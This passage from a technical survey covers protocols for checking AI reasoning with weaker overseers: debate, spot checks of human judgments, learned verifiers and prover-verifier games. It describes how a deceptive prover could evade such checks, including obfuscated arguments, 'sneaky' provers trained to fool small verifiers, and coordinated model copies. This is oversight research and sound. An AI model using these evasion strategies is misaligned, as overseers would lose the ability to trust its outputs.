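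The protocol saves nothing when every step depends on the one before, because D is then about as large as the running time. For such computations, Chen, Hong and colleagues have the prover commit to the machine's state at regular intervals, which divides one long claim into many shorter ones. A random sample would probably miss a single false claim among them, so their protocol uses checksums and further questions to ensure that any lie makes many entries inconsistent. The verifier then samples a few and repeats the procedure within the intervals. A polynomial-time verifier can check computations of up to n^(c log n) steps this way, for any constant c, if they need only polynomial memory. The prover's running time is polynomial in that of the computation.

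### Reading three bits of a proof

Sampling also works on a written proof if the prover encodes it suitably. In an ordinary trace of a million lines with one false step, a reader who checks 100 random lines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the error. A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is rewritten so that any attempt to prove a false claim fails a large share of the possible spot checks. By the PCP theorem, a verifier needs to read only a constant number of bits, however long the proof is, and Harsha (2004) notes in *Robust PCPs of Proximity and Shorter PCPs* that three are enough.

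One three-bit check leaves a substantial chance of error, but repeating the check reduces that chance quickly. If a false proof passed each check 60% of the time, it would pass 50 independent checks, which read 150 bits in total, about once in 100 billion tries.

The proof must be fixed before the verifier chooses which bits to read. Otherwise, the model could generate each bit on request and adapt its answers to the questions. Developers can prevent this by first storing the whole proof or having the model send a cryptographic fingerprint of it.

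Another way to stop a prover from adapting is to question two provers that can't communicate. Czerner and colleagues use this setup to check resolution proofs. On formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 conditions, their verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a program that reads the whole proof, but the provers did about 150 times as much work as an ordinary solver. The researchers warn that a verifier can't test whether two provers are independent, so they consider the method unsuitable for security. Two copies of the same AI model would raise the same doubt, since they might give coordinated answers without exchanging messages.

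### How shallow can the verifier be?

The verifiers described so far run in polynomial time, and one forward pass can't carry out every polynomial-time computation if TC0 and P differ. But in sum-check, every question is a random number, so the verifier can postpone its calculations until the last answer arrives, then have the prover write them out as a complete trace. As shown earlier, an AC0 circuit can check such a trace.

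Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that every interactive proof can take this form, with purely random questions. A constant-depth verifier can therefore confirm anything in PSPACE. Without questions, the same circuits can check only claims in NP, so an overseer with little depth could gain a lot from asking them.

The verifier can be weaker still. Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues (2007), in *Verifying and decoding in constant depth*, showed that interactive proofs need only an NC0 verifier, the kind of circuit described earlier in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits, if a constant number of rounds is added. Rothblum (2009), a co-author of the paper, presents the result in his doctoral thesis as a general transformation that reduces the verifier's parallel running time to a constant. As before, the verifier delegates its own work to the prover it is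 checking.

An NC0 verifier can't make its error arbitrarily small. If its verdict depends on ten bits, for example, it wrongly accepts some false claims with probability at least about one in a thousand. An AC0 verifier can avoid this limit by combining many repetitions with one large AND gate.

Without interaction, NC0 circuits are much more limited. *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues, 2013) proves that they can't verify proofs of the claim that most bits in a string are 1. They can verify proofs that a list of shuffles returns the objects to their starting order. Such a proof gives the combined effect of the shuffles up to each point, and the circuit reconstructs each shuffle by undoing the previous combined shuffle and then applying the next.

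### When the computation includes human judgment

All these protocols need a precise description of the computation. A developer checking whether a long contract is sound has no such description, because a lawyer has to judge whether each clause is acceptable. Theorists represent the lawyer as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. An oracle can also represent outside data, such as the web.

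Sum-check fails here because its final test evaluates a polynomial at arbitrary numbers. A lawyer can judge whether a clause is acceptable, but can't say what the judgment would be if "acceptable" had the value 5. The proof of IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, which means it doesn't work for every oracle the computation might consult.

No cleverer protocol can work for every such computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite an impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan and explain the intuition behind it. Suppose the answer is whether a lawyer would approve an odd or even number of 1,000 clauses. One wrong judgment changes the answer, so a verifier that can't predict the lawyer has to check all 1,000.

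### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way around this obstacle in 2018. One model, the proponent, defends a claim before a judge, and another, the critic, attacks it. If the proponent gives a false final arrangement for 1,000 shuffles, it must also state the arrangement after 500, and the critic chooses the half that contains an error. After ten such rounds, only one shuffle is in dispute, which the judge checks. With computationally unlimited debaters, debate can also decide every problem in PSPACE, and unlike the single-prover result, this result relativizes.

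The idea has precursors in work on outsourced computing. *Competing Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* describes a customer who gives the same computation to two cloud providers and can identify the correct answer if at least one provider is reliable.

Real debaters have limited computing power. To account for this, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2024, in which both debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does much less computation. Hammond and Adam-Day report that, under suitable assumptions, debate can verify any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of human judgments. The honest debater must be able to carry out the computation and find the opponent's false step.

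An honest critic can't always find that step. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a proponent divides a false claim into many plausible parts, and neither debater can efficiently find the false one. If there are 100 parts and one is false, a critic who guesses has a 1% chance of picking it. If the proponent divides the false part the same way twice more, the critic's chance of following the error through all three levels is one in a million.

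In 2025 Brown-Cohen and co-authors responded with prover-estimator debate. The critic assigns a probability to each part, and the proponent must choose one to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low. This works if the division is stable, meaning small errors in the parts don't overturn the conclusion. However, the guarantee covers average performance over many questions, and the critic's best strategy may depend in complicated ways on the proponent's.

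*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which Brown-Cohen co-wrote, removed both weaknesses. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 research papers support it, and the proponent says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a 26% chance of finding a wrong entry, without knowing which ones are wrong. If the proponent lists only 50 supporting papers, the chance may be as low as 2%. The critic may then object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the proponent loses.

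The protocol measures sensitivity with a number ρ, the fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, we give each part of the argument a weight, so that every set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ = 50. A critic who picks parts in proportion to these weights finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, therefore,

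chance of catching a false claim ≥ ρ^(−d)

If a false claim is split into 99 parts at each of five levels and ρ is at most 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching it. About 4,700 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would catch it with 99% probability. Examining every part at the lowest level would take 9.5 billion judgments.

In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual claim. Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol that can only submit questions to human judges and read their answers must ask at least about ρ^d questions to find the flaw.

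That lower bound matters for deductive arguments. In a proof with 1,000 necessary steps, one false step breaks the conclusion, so ρ = 1,000. Sampling then saves essentially nothing over checking every step. This kind of debate suits claims supported by much overlapping evidence. This kind of debate also treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. If a judge erred on 1% of the final questions, an honest proponent would lose about 47 of the 4,700 debates.

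### One model and a sample of judgments

Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that developers can rely on two models of equal ability, one of which has an incentive to be truthful. They return to a single prover and avoid the impossibility result by restricting the computation or the oracle.

Their first restriction is that the computation must be ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a review of many contracts involves a million judgments and tolerates errors in up to 1% of them. One version of the protocol has four steps.

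1. The model carries out the review, lists all the questions and predicted human answers, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list.
2. It proves, using a method that Joe Kilian introduced in 1992, that the review produces the claimed result if the listed answers are right.
3. The verifier picks 200 entries at random. The model reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint.
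4. A person answers those 200 questions, and the verifier compares the answers.

If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the sample misses all the wrong ones with probability at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. If no more than 1% are wrong, robustness guarantees that the result is still correct. So the verifier only needs to establish that errors are rare.

The next table uses the same example of a million judgments and a 1% tolerance. The target error is 2^(−σ) with σ = 20, about one in a million. The first two rows ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

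| Computation | Security holds against | Judgments to check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions independent of earlier answers | Any prover | σ/ε | 2,000 |
| Robust, d levels of questions that depend on earlier answers | Any prover | σd/ε | 10,000 for five levels |
| Robust, either kind | Polynomial-time provers | 2/ε per run | 200 per run, 4,000 for 20 runs |
| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | 1 |

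The third row is the four-step protocol above, for which Chen and colleagues prove an error of at most one half per run. The bound depends on the model being unable to construct two lists with the same fingerprint. If it could, it might wait to see which entries the verifier picked and then reveal whichever list had the right answers there. The model's inability to do this is a cryptographic conjecture, and the overseer has to trust that it holds for a model stronger than itself.

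In the last row, one question is enough for the same reason that sum-check works. The model encodes its questions as one polynomial and the answers as another. If any answer is wrong, the answer polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point, so the verifier compares them at a single random point. This doesn't work with a human oracle, because the random point almost never corresponds to a real question. Any database can be turned into a suitable polynomial, but someone the verifier trusts must be able to evaluate it at the random point.

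It is unclear how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, but they haven't tested their protocols in practice. The verifier also needs a description of the whole computation in advance, whereas in debate the proponent can divide the claim as the argument proceeds. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to describe.

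### Language models as prover and verifier

The guarantees make different demands on the models.

| Method | The honest model must be able to | The guarantee also assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-check and related proofs | Carry out the computation and encode it exactly | A precise description and unpredictable random numbers |
| Two isolated provers | The same | The provers can't coordinate their answers |
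| Doubly-efficient debate | Find the opponent's false step | At least one debater is honest |
| Debate with limited sensitivity | Divide the claim into parts that tolerate some errors | The critic follows the sampling rule and the judge is right |
| Spot checks of a robust computation | Predict most human judgments correctly | For the cheapest version, unbroken cryptography |

The verifier in the first two rows is a short program, so developers don't need a weaker AI model for that role. When the claims are in ordinary language, the verifier has to be a weaker model or a person, and either can make mistakes.

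Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested this with a prover and a verifier that weren't specially trained for either role. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its choice with three to five separate claims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. They counted an answer as reliable if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it. Two of their prover-verifier pairs produced these results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

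| Prover and verifier | Answers counted as reliable | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | about 54% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |

The smaller model's verdict therefore carried useful information about the larger model's answers. Some of the difference may come from easy questions, where the prover is usually right and has no reason to change its answer. The provers also weren't trying to mislead, so these figures are weak evidence about soundness, which must hold against even the worst possible prover.

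On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the signal disappeared for weaker pairs of models, and the answers the verifier accepted were sometimes less accurate than those it rejected. More questioning won't reliably fix this, because a verifier that doesn't know the relevant chemistry will probably miss the same error every time.

Hammond and Adam-Day propose training the verifier instead, so that it learns what to ask from examples with known answers. In theory, the claims these neural interactive proofs can verify depend on the format. One message from the prover allows a verifier to check claims in NP, and many rounds extend this to PSPACE. Two provers that can't communicate with each other extend it to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. These results assume that the networks can represent the required strategies, and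 they don't guarantee that training will find them.

Self-proving models, which Noga Amit and co-authors introduced in 2024, keep the verifier fixed and train only the prover. Their example is the greatest common divisor. A model that answers 12 for 60 and 84 can add that 12 = 3 × 60 − 2 × 84. Every common divisor of 60 and 84 also divides the right-hand side, so none is larger than 12, and the verifier only has to confirm the equation and that 12 divides both numbers. Because soundness depends only on the verifier, it holds for every input, however badly the training went. The model may fail to prove some correct answers, since completeness holds only on average. The method also requires a task that already has an interactive proof, which excludes most questions that depend on human judgment.

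## Can a model learn to check reasoning, and can reasoning be trained to be checkable?

A two-layer transformer can check a complete shuffle trace, but developers still have to find suitable weights by training on examples. Training can fail because too many wrong checkers also fit the examples. It can also get stuck before it finds a checker that fits, even on tasks as basic as parity. Learning theory mostly studies how many examples it takes to rule out the wrong checkers.

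### How many traces must a checker see?

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Maria-Florina Balcan and three co-authors, studies how to learn a verifier from labeled reasoning traces. The learner starts with a set of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It receives random traces from a fixed source, each marked as valid or with its first faulty step, and picks any candidate that judges all the traces correctly.

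Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, perhaps 1,000 different language models. A candidate that errs on at least 1% of traces judges m random examples correctly with probability at most 0.99^m. The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most 1,000 × 0.99^m, which falls below 1% once m reaches 1,152. In general, it is enough to have

m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where |H| is the number of candidates, ε the error rate we tolerate and δ the chance that the learner picks a worse verifier. A million candidates would need only 1,843 examples.

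The bound is less reassuring for a neural network, where every setting of the weights is a candidate. With a billion 16-bit weights, the bound comes to about a trillion traces. Networks often learn from far fewer, so the bound is too pessimistic to predict how much data a real overseer needs. It also doesn't provide a way to find a candidate that fits.

### Traces that react to the checker

The guarantee covers only traces from the same source as the training examples. If a verifier rejects a reasoner's fifth step, the reasoner will naturally try another, and keep trying until the verifier accepts. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of false traces and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will accept at least one of 100 false attempts, even without any intent to deceive.

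The 1% figure may not hold for the later attempts either. The reasoner wrote them in response to the verifier's feedback, so they may look unlike anything in the training data.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, a "trustable" verifier, which on most problems must reject every false trace, however the reasoner produced it. The number of examples needed depends on how many correct traces each problem has. The table uses their bounds with δ = 1%.

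| What the verifier must do | What each example shows | 1,000 candidates | 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 99% of familiar traces correctly | A trace with its first fault marked | 1,152 | 1,843 |
| Accept exactly the correct traces, on 99% of problems | All the correct traces for one problem | 1,152 | 1,843 |
| Accept no false trace, and accept 90% of correct ones on 99% of problems | One random correct trace | about 700,000 | about 690 million |

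Shuffles belong in the second row because each problem has only one correct trace. In a problem with eight shuffles, each of the eight lines has one right arrangement and 119 wrong ones, so the correct trace yields 8 × 119 = 952 examples of a first wrong step. Every false trace first differs from the correct one at some line, so it contains one of those 952 mistakes.

When a problem has many correct traces, the learner may see only one of them. It can still avoid accepting false traces if it accepts a trace only when every candidate verifier that fits the examples accepts it. This rule needs the much larger number of examples in the last row, and for some sets of candidates every learner needs many examples. Suppose the possible traces fall into 1,000 groups, and each candidate rejects one group and accepts the rest. The learner cannot tell from correct traces which of the unseen groups is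 the false one. After 250 examples, any verifier that accepts at least half the correct traces still has at least a one in three chance of accepting a false one.

A verifier can be learned from even fewer examples if validity breaks down into separate rules. Suppose a trace is valid when it uses only permitted rules from a list of 20, and the learner doesn't know which of the roughly one million possible sets of rules is the permitted one. A verifier that accepts a trace only if it has seen every rule in it used in correct traces will never accept an invalid trace. It needs about 25,000 examples, ignoring a constant factor, instead of 690 million. A format with small, explicit steps can therefore make a checker easier to learn as well as shallower.

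### Bad steps accepted and good steps rejected

*Verify to Amplify*, by some of the same researchers, does not assume that traces come from a fixed source. In each round, the verifier receives a trace that may depend on all its previous verdicts. It names the first faulty step or accepts the trace, and then an expert reveals the correct verdict. The verifier makes a soundness mistake if it places the first fault too late or misses it, and a completeness mistake if it places the fault too early.

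If accepting a bad step and rejecting a good one count equally as mistakes, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so a verifier that starts with 1,000 makes at most nine mistakes, whatever traces it receives. A verifier that must never accept a bad step can wrongly reject as many as 999 good ones.

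That worst case occurs when each candidate forbids a different single step. A verifier that must make no soundness mistakes has to reject every new step, because some remaining candidate forbids it. If it may make one soundness mistake, it can accept every step until the expert points out the forbidden one, and it makes no mistakes after that. If the penalty is 500 for accepting a bad step and 1 for rejecting a good one, the total penalty is at most 500 under the accepting policy and can reach 999 under the rejecting policy. The rejecting policy has the lower worst-case penalty only when accepting a bad step is penalized more than 999 times as heavily as rejecting a good one.

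Allowing a few soundness mistakes doesn't always help this much. In another example, where the candidates correspond to directions in d-dimensional space, the total number of mistakes is unbounded unless the verifier is allowed at least d − 1 soundness mistakes.

### Strengthening a weak reasoner

A learned verifier can also improve the reasoner it checks. Suppose a weak reasoner has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step whenever its work so far is correct. On its own, it completes a 20-step trace without error about once in a million attempts. With a reliable verifier, it can retry each step until the verifier accepts one. Up to sixteen tries per step are enough to complete more than 99.9% of traces. If the verifier rejects all sixteen, the system outputs "I don't know".

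When the verifier is learned and imperfect, *Verify to Amplify* bounds the chance of a wrong trace by the verifier's rate of soundness mistakes alone. Completeness mistakes mainly produce more "I don't know" answers. The method also works with several reasoners that have different skills, as long as at least one of them has a fair chance of success at each step.

However, the result assumes that the reasoner can continue from any correct beginning, so the expert who trains the verifier must reject valid steps that lead to dead ends as well as errors. Recognising a dead end may take as much work as solving the problem, so some shallow overseers cannot serve as this kind of verifier even when they can check validity.

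The verifier also has to train on the consequences of its own mistakes. In one construction, the reasoner proposes a hidden bad step only after the verifier has wrongly rejected a good one. A perfect verifier never triggers this behaviour, so recordings of one don't show it. A learner that trains on m such recordings must either reject a substantial share of good steps or accept bad ones at a rate of at least about d/m, where d measures the complexity of the set of candidates. Training on its own interactions reduces that rate to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

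### Prover-verifier games

Developers can also train the reasoner to write traces that a weak checker can judge. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed doing this with two neural networks. The prover sees a yes-or-no problem and sends a message, and the verifier reads the message and answers. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. The prover therefore gains by helping the verifier when the true answer is "yes" and by deceiving it when the true answer is "no".

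Whether this produces honest proofs depends on which player commits to a strategy first. The table describes the equilibria, the outcomes where neither player could do better by changing its strategy.

| Order of play | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits first, before the problem is known | The equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols |
| Both commit at once, before the problem is known | Complete and sound protocols are equilibria, but so is ignoring the prover |
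| Prover commits first, before the problem is known | The prover's best strategy is to send nothing informative |
| Problem is known before the verifier commits | The verifier can simply output that problem's answer and needs no proof |

In the third row, the verifier would use any clue in the messages to recognise the "no" cases, so the prover does best to give no clues. In the first row, the verifier can choose a sound test knowing that the prover will adapt to it. The prover can then get a "yes" only by sending a real proof.

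Anil and colleagues tried the game on images of 10 × 10 squares that contain a small plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to determine whether the plus was a particular colour but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. When the plus was the other colour, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

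When the researchers then froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages against it, the verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted all of them. It had learned to rely on the messages because nothing in its training rewarded checking them.

### OpenAI's legibility experiment

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, brought the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics. Each round of training had two phases:

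1. The verifier, a much smaller model, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions by the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned by reinforcement to play two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earned reward for solutions that were incorrect and convinced the verifier.

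Both models restarted from their original weights in the next round, and only the verifier's training data changed. Over the rounds, sneaky provers needed more and more training to find an error the verifier would miss. After the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack the researchers tried. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round.

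Training worked poorly when the gap in ability between prover and verifier was too wide or too narrow. It became unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's budget, perhaps because such a model can't do the checking at all. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they don't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

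People also judged the solutions, with 45 seconds for each one. When the prover was trained only to answer correctly, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge at the end of training as at the start, although the prover had become much better at the problems. Sneaky solutions that fooled the small verifier also became harder for people to catch, but this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

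Training for readability reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. The experiment also used only one set of easy problems with known answers. Its soundness is weaker than in complexity theory because the verifier faced a few kinds of attack by provers of the same family, not every possible prover.

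### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the checker. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A translator learns to turn the solver's work into a convincing solution with the same answer, while a sneaky translator learns to argue for wrong answers. They prove that at equilibrium the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts that answer exactly when it is correct.

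The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion.

| Model | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit because the prover in the ordinary game had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused much of its loss of accuracy. They also didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check. The translator only has to preserve the solver's answer, so its text can be valid without being faithful to the solver's reasoning.

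Researchers disagree about what makes a reasoning trace legible. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), some measure how well weak verifiers reject bad responses, while others ask people or a strong AI judge whether they can follow the text. A strong judge may overestimate how legible a trace is to a weak overseer, because a trace can read smoothly and still skip reasoning that only a strong model can supply.

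### Training a model to judge its own answers

Learning to solve problems doesn't reliably teach a model to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. They rewarded one version for correct answers and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right, using batches split evenly between right and wrong answers. Both versions then judged solutions by a different model, a 7-billion-parameter reasoner distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

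| Parameters | Judged correctly before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The two smaller models improved only when trained to judge. The largest improved almost as much when trained to solve problems, so the two skills may become less separate as models grow.

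More surprisingly, the models trained only to judge became about as good at solving problems as the models trained to solve them. Their average accuracy across six sets of problems was 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, against 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the models trained to solve. The largest judge-trained model used about a quarter as many tokens as its solve-trained counterpart. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to recognise when its solution was probably wrong and so wrote fewer pointless checks. Training models to do both worked better than training them only to solve.

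Another possible explanation is that judging an answer without a full trace often requires solving the problem, so practice at judging also gives practice at solving. If so, practice at solving should have improved judging in all three models, but the improvement was clear only in the largest. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, so the training did not teach the models to find the faulty step in a trace. The best model still misjudged about three solutions in ten.

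## Do the theorems predict what trained models can do?

Expressivity results depend on modelling assumptions and don't establish what models will learn in training. Kolaitis and Sengupta therefore see relating these results to real trained models as a central challenge for the field. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026), Awni Altabaa, Tobias Schnabel and Kiran Tomlinson derived predictions from seven theories for 19 tasks and compared them with how trained models performed.

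### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Each theory sorts tasks into easy and hard ones for a single forward pass. The tasks include parity, majority, binary addition, bracket matching, looking up items in a list and finding routes through a network. Altabaa and colleagues ran three tests:

- **Learning from examples.** They trained a four-layer transformer on inputs of one size, from 8 to 256, and tested it on new inputs of the same size. A task counted as easy if at least one run reached 90% accuracy at size 256, on a scale where guessing scores 0%.
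- **Longer inputs.** They trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, and one success was enough.
- **Pretrained models.** They gave the tasks to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off, up to size 128. The best model's result counted.

The table shows how many predictions were right. The last row is a baseline that predicts "hard" for every task.

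| Theory | How it models a transformer | Learning from examples (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Pretrained models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each position copies from one earlier position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | The same, but reading in both directions | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | Attention averages, at log precision | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Attention counts earlier positions | 16 | 13 | 12 |
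| MPC | Machines exchange messages in rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Little information crosses any cut in the text | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Some functions are hard to learn | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Baseline | – | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP does clearly better than the baseline on the small transformers trained from scratch. TC0, the usual bound on one forward pass, does worse than the baseline in all three tests. On pretrained models, every theory does worse than the baseline.

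### Why "hard" predictions hold up better

Adding up the predictions of all seven theories shows that most of the errors are tasks wrongly predicted to be easy.

| Test | "Hard" predictions that were right | "Easy" predictions that were right | Tasks that turned out hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples | 34 of 40 | 47 of 83 | 11 of 19 |
| Longer inputs | 27 of 34 | 33 of 68 | 10 of 16 |
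| Pretrained models | 38 of 40 | 11 of 69 | 15 of 17 |

Part of the difference exists because most tasks turned out to be hard. But in the learning test, 85% of the "hard" predictions were right, even though only 58% of the tasks were hard.

The two kinds of prediction also rest on different evidence. A task counts as easy under TC0 if the bound doesn't exclude it, but transformers of fixed width probably can't solve everything in TC0. A task counts as easy under C-RASP if someone can write a program for it and translate the program into weights, but training starts from random weights and may never reach those weights. An impossibility proof covers every setting of the weights, including whatever training finds.

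So if a proof shows that one pass can't check a certain kind of trace, developers have good reason not to rely on a one-pass overseer for it. They still have to train and test a one-pass checker even when a proof shows that one exists.

### Majority and one-hop retrieval

Impossibility results can still mislead if they omit something that real transformers do. In the learning test, all six "hard" predictions that turned out wrong concern majority or a single lookup.

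The star-free, AC0 and BAPO results all predict that majority is hard, because they assume that each attention head selects only a fixed number of positions. Majority requires comparing two counts, which real attention can do by averaging over the whole text. The small transformers learned majority and still succeeded on inputs eight times as long as their training inputs.

In one-hop retrieval, the model finds the previous occurrence of the last symbol and gives the symbol that follows it. For "d a c b a", the answer is c. C-RASP predicts that this is hard because its programs count positions and can't select one by matching its content to the current symbol. The small transformers learned the task at every size, and 5 of the 27 combinations also solved it on longer inputs.

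This doesn't contradict the exact match between C-RASP and transformers described earlier, because that match doesn't account for program size. For a related task with 2^m keys to search, Altabaa and colleagues prove that a C-RASP program must have size at least about 2^m/m, while one softmax attention head needs a width of only about m. For a million keys, ignoring constants, that means a program size of at least roughly 50,000 and a head width of roughly 20.

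Only two "hard" predictions came from TC0, both about finding routes through a network, and neither was wrong. By contrast, limits that assume hard attention are weak evidence about what a real overseer can't do.

### The parts of a route check

Two of the tasks are the building blocks of the route check described earlier. One is to decide whether a particular link appears in a list of links. The other is to decide whether every bit in a string is 1, which is how a checker combines the results of its tests.

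The small transformers easily learned to test whether all bits are 1, but they failed to learn the link test from final answers alone. When the training data also marked whether each listed link was the one in question, they solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. Altabaa and colleagues also moved the question in front of the list in this version, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests training overseers on verdicts about individual steps as well as whole traces.

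With reasoning off, the pretrained models solved only these two tasks at size 128. They failed at finding routes, which fits the theory that checking a route takes less depth than finding one, but the study did not test whether they could check a whole route.

Chaining lookups was much harder. The small transformers learned two hops only at size 8 and never learned three, although five of the six theories that cover the task predict that both are easy.

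With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at size 128, but not bracket matching, binary addition or one task that combines three lookups. The bracket failures probably come from the answer format, which required listing every legal next symbol after each bracket. On addition, between 3% and 25% of the responses ran out of tokens, but excluding them would not change the grade. One-pass predictions are therefore of little use for judging an overseer that is allowed to reason before giving its verdict.

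### Why training misses parity

Parity is in TC0, because a circuit with majority gates can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. But the small transformers failed to learn it even for eight-bit strings. With 65,536 training examples, their accuracy on those same examples was between 50% and 59%. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so the training data repeated them many times, and a 256-entry lookup table could have classified them all correctly.

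The star-free, AC0 and C-RASP results all predicted this failure, but they only rule out expressing parity across all input lengths, so they can't explain a failure at eight bits. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation based on how training works. It defines a function's average sensitivity as the number of input bits that would each change its output if flipped, averaged over all inputs.

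| Function | Average sensitivity for n bits | For 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | Proportional to √n | About 8 |
| Parity | n | 100 |

When attention averages over n positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to turn each such change into the opposite answer. It can do this with very large weights or with layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of the values and so enlarges small differences. Either way, a slight change to the weights disturbs the result.

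Hahn and Rofin measure this by nudging all the weights a small distance in a random direction. For a network that outputs +1 or −1, they prove that on long enough inputs

average squared change in output ≥ average sensitivity / n − a small term

where the small term shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1, which is also the error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. So however small the nudge, it ruins the network on long enough inputs. For majority, the right-hand side tends to zero, so the theorem sets no such limit.

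The weights that compute parity are therefore isolated. Training improves a network in small steps, and nearby weights give little sign that a solution is close. But the theorem describes only the weights around a solution, not the path that training takes, and it covers only transformers with bidirectional attention.

Transformers can learn parity at short lengths. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and analysed the runs that succeeded. The solutions for parity became more fragile as the strings got longer, while those for majority and the first bit stayed far more robust. At 25 bits, the error dropped suddenly, just as the network became fragile.

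Writing out the parity after each bit removes the difficulty, because each step then depends only on the previous parity and the next bit. Networks trained this way stayed robust at around 300 bits. Checking such a trace also breaks down into small tests. The check's average sensitivity over random traces is tiny, but nearly all random traces are invalid. The verdict matters most on valid traces, and there a checker has to be highly sensitive, because changing any entry should turn acceptance into rejection.

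### Tracking variables

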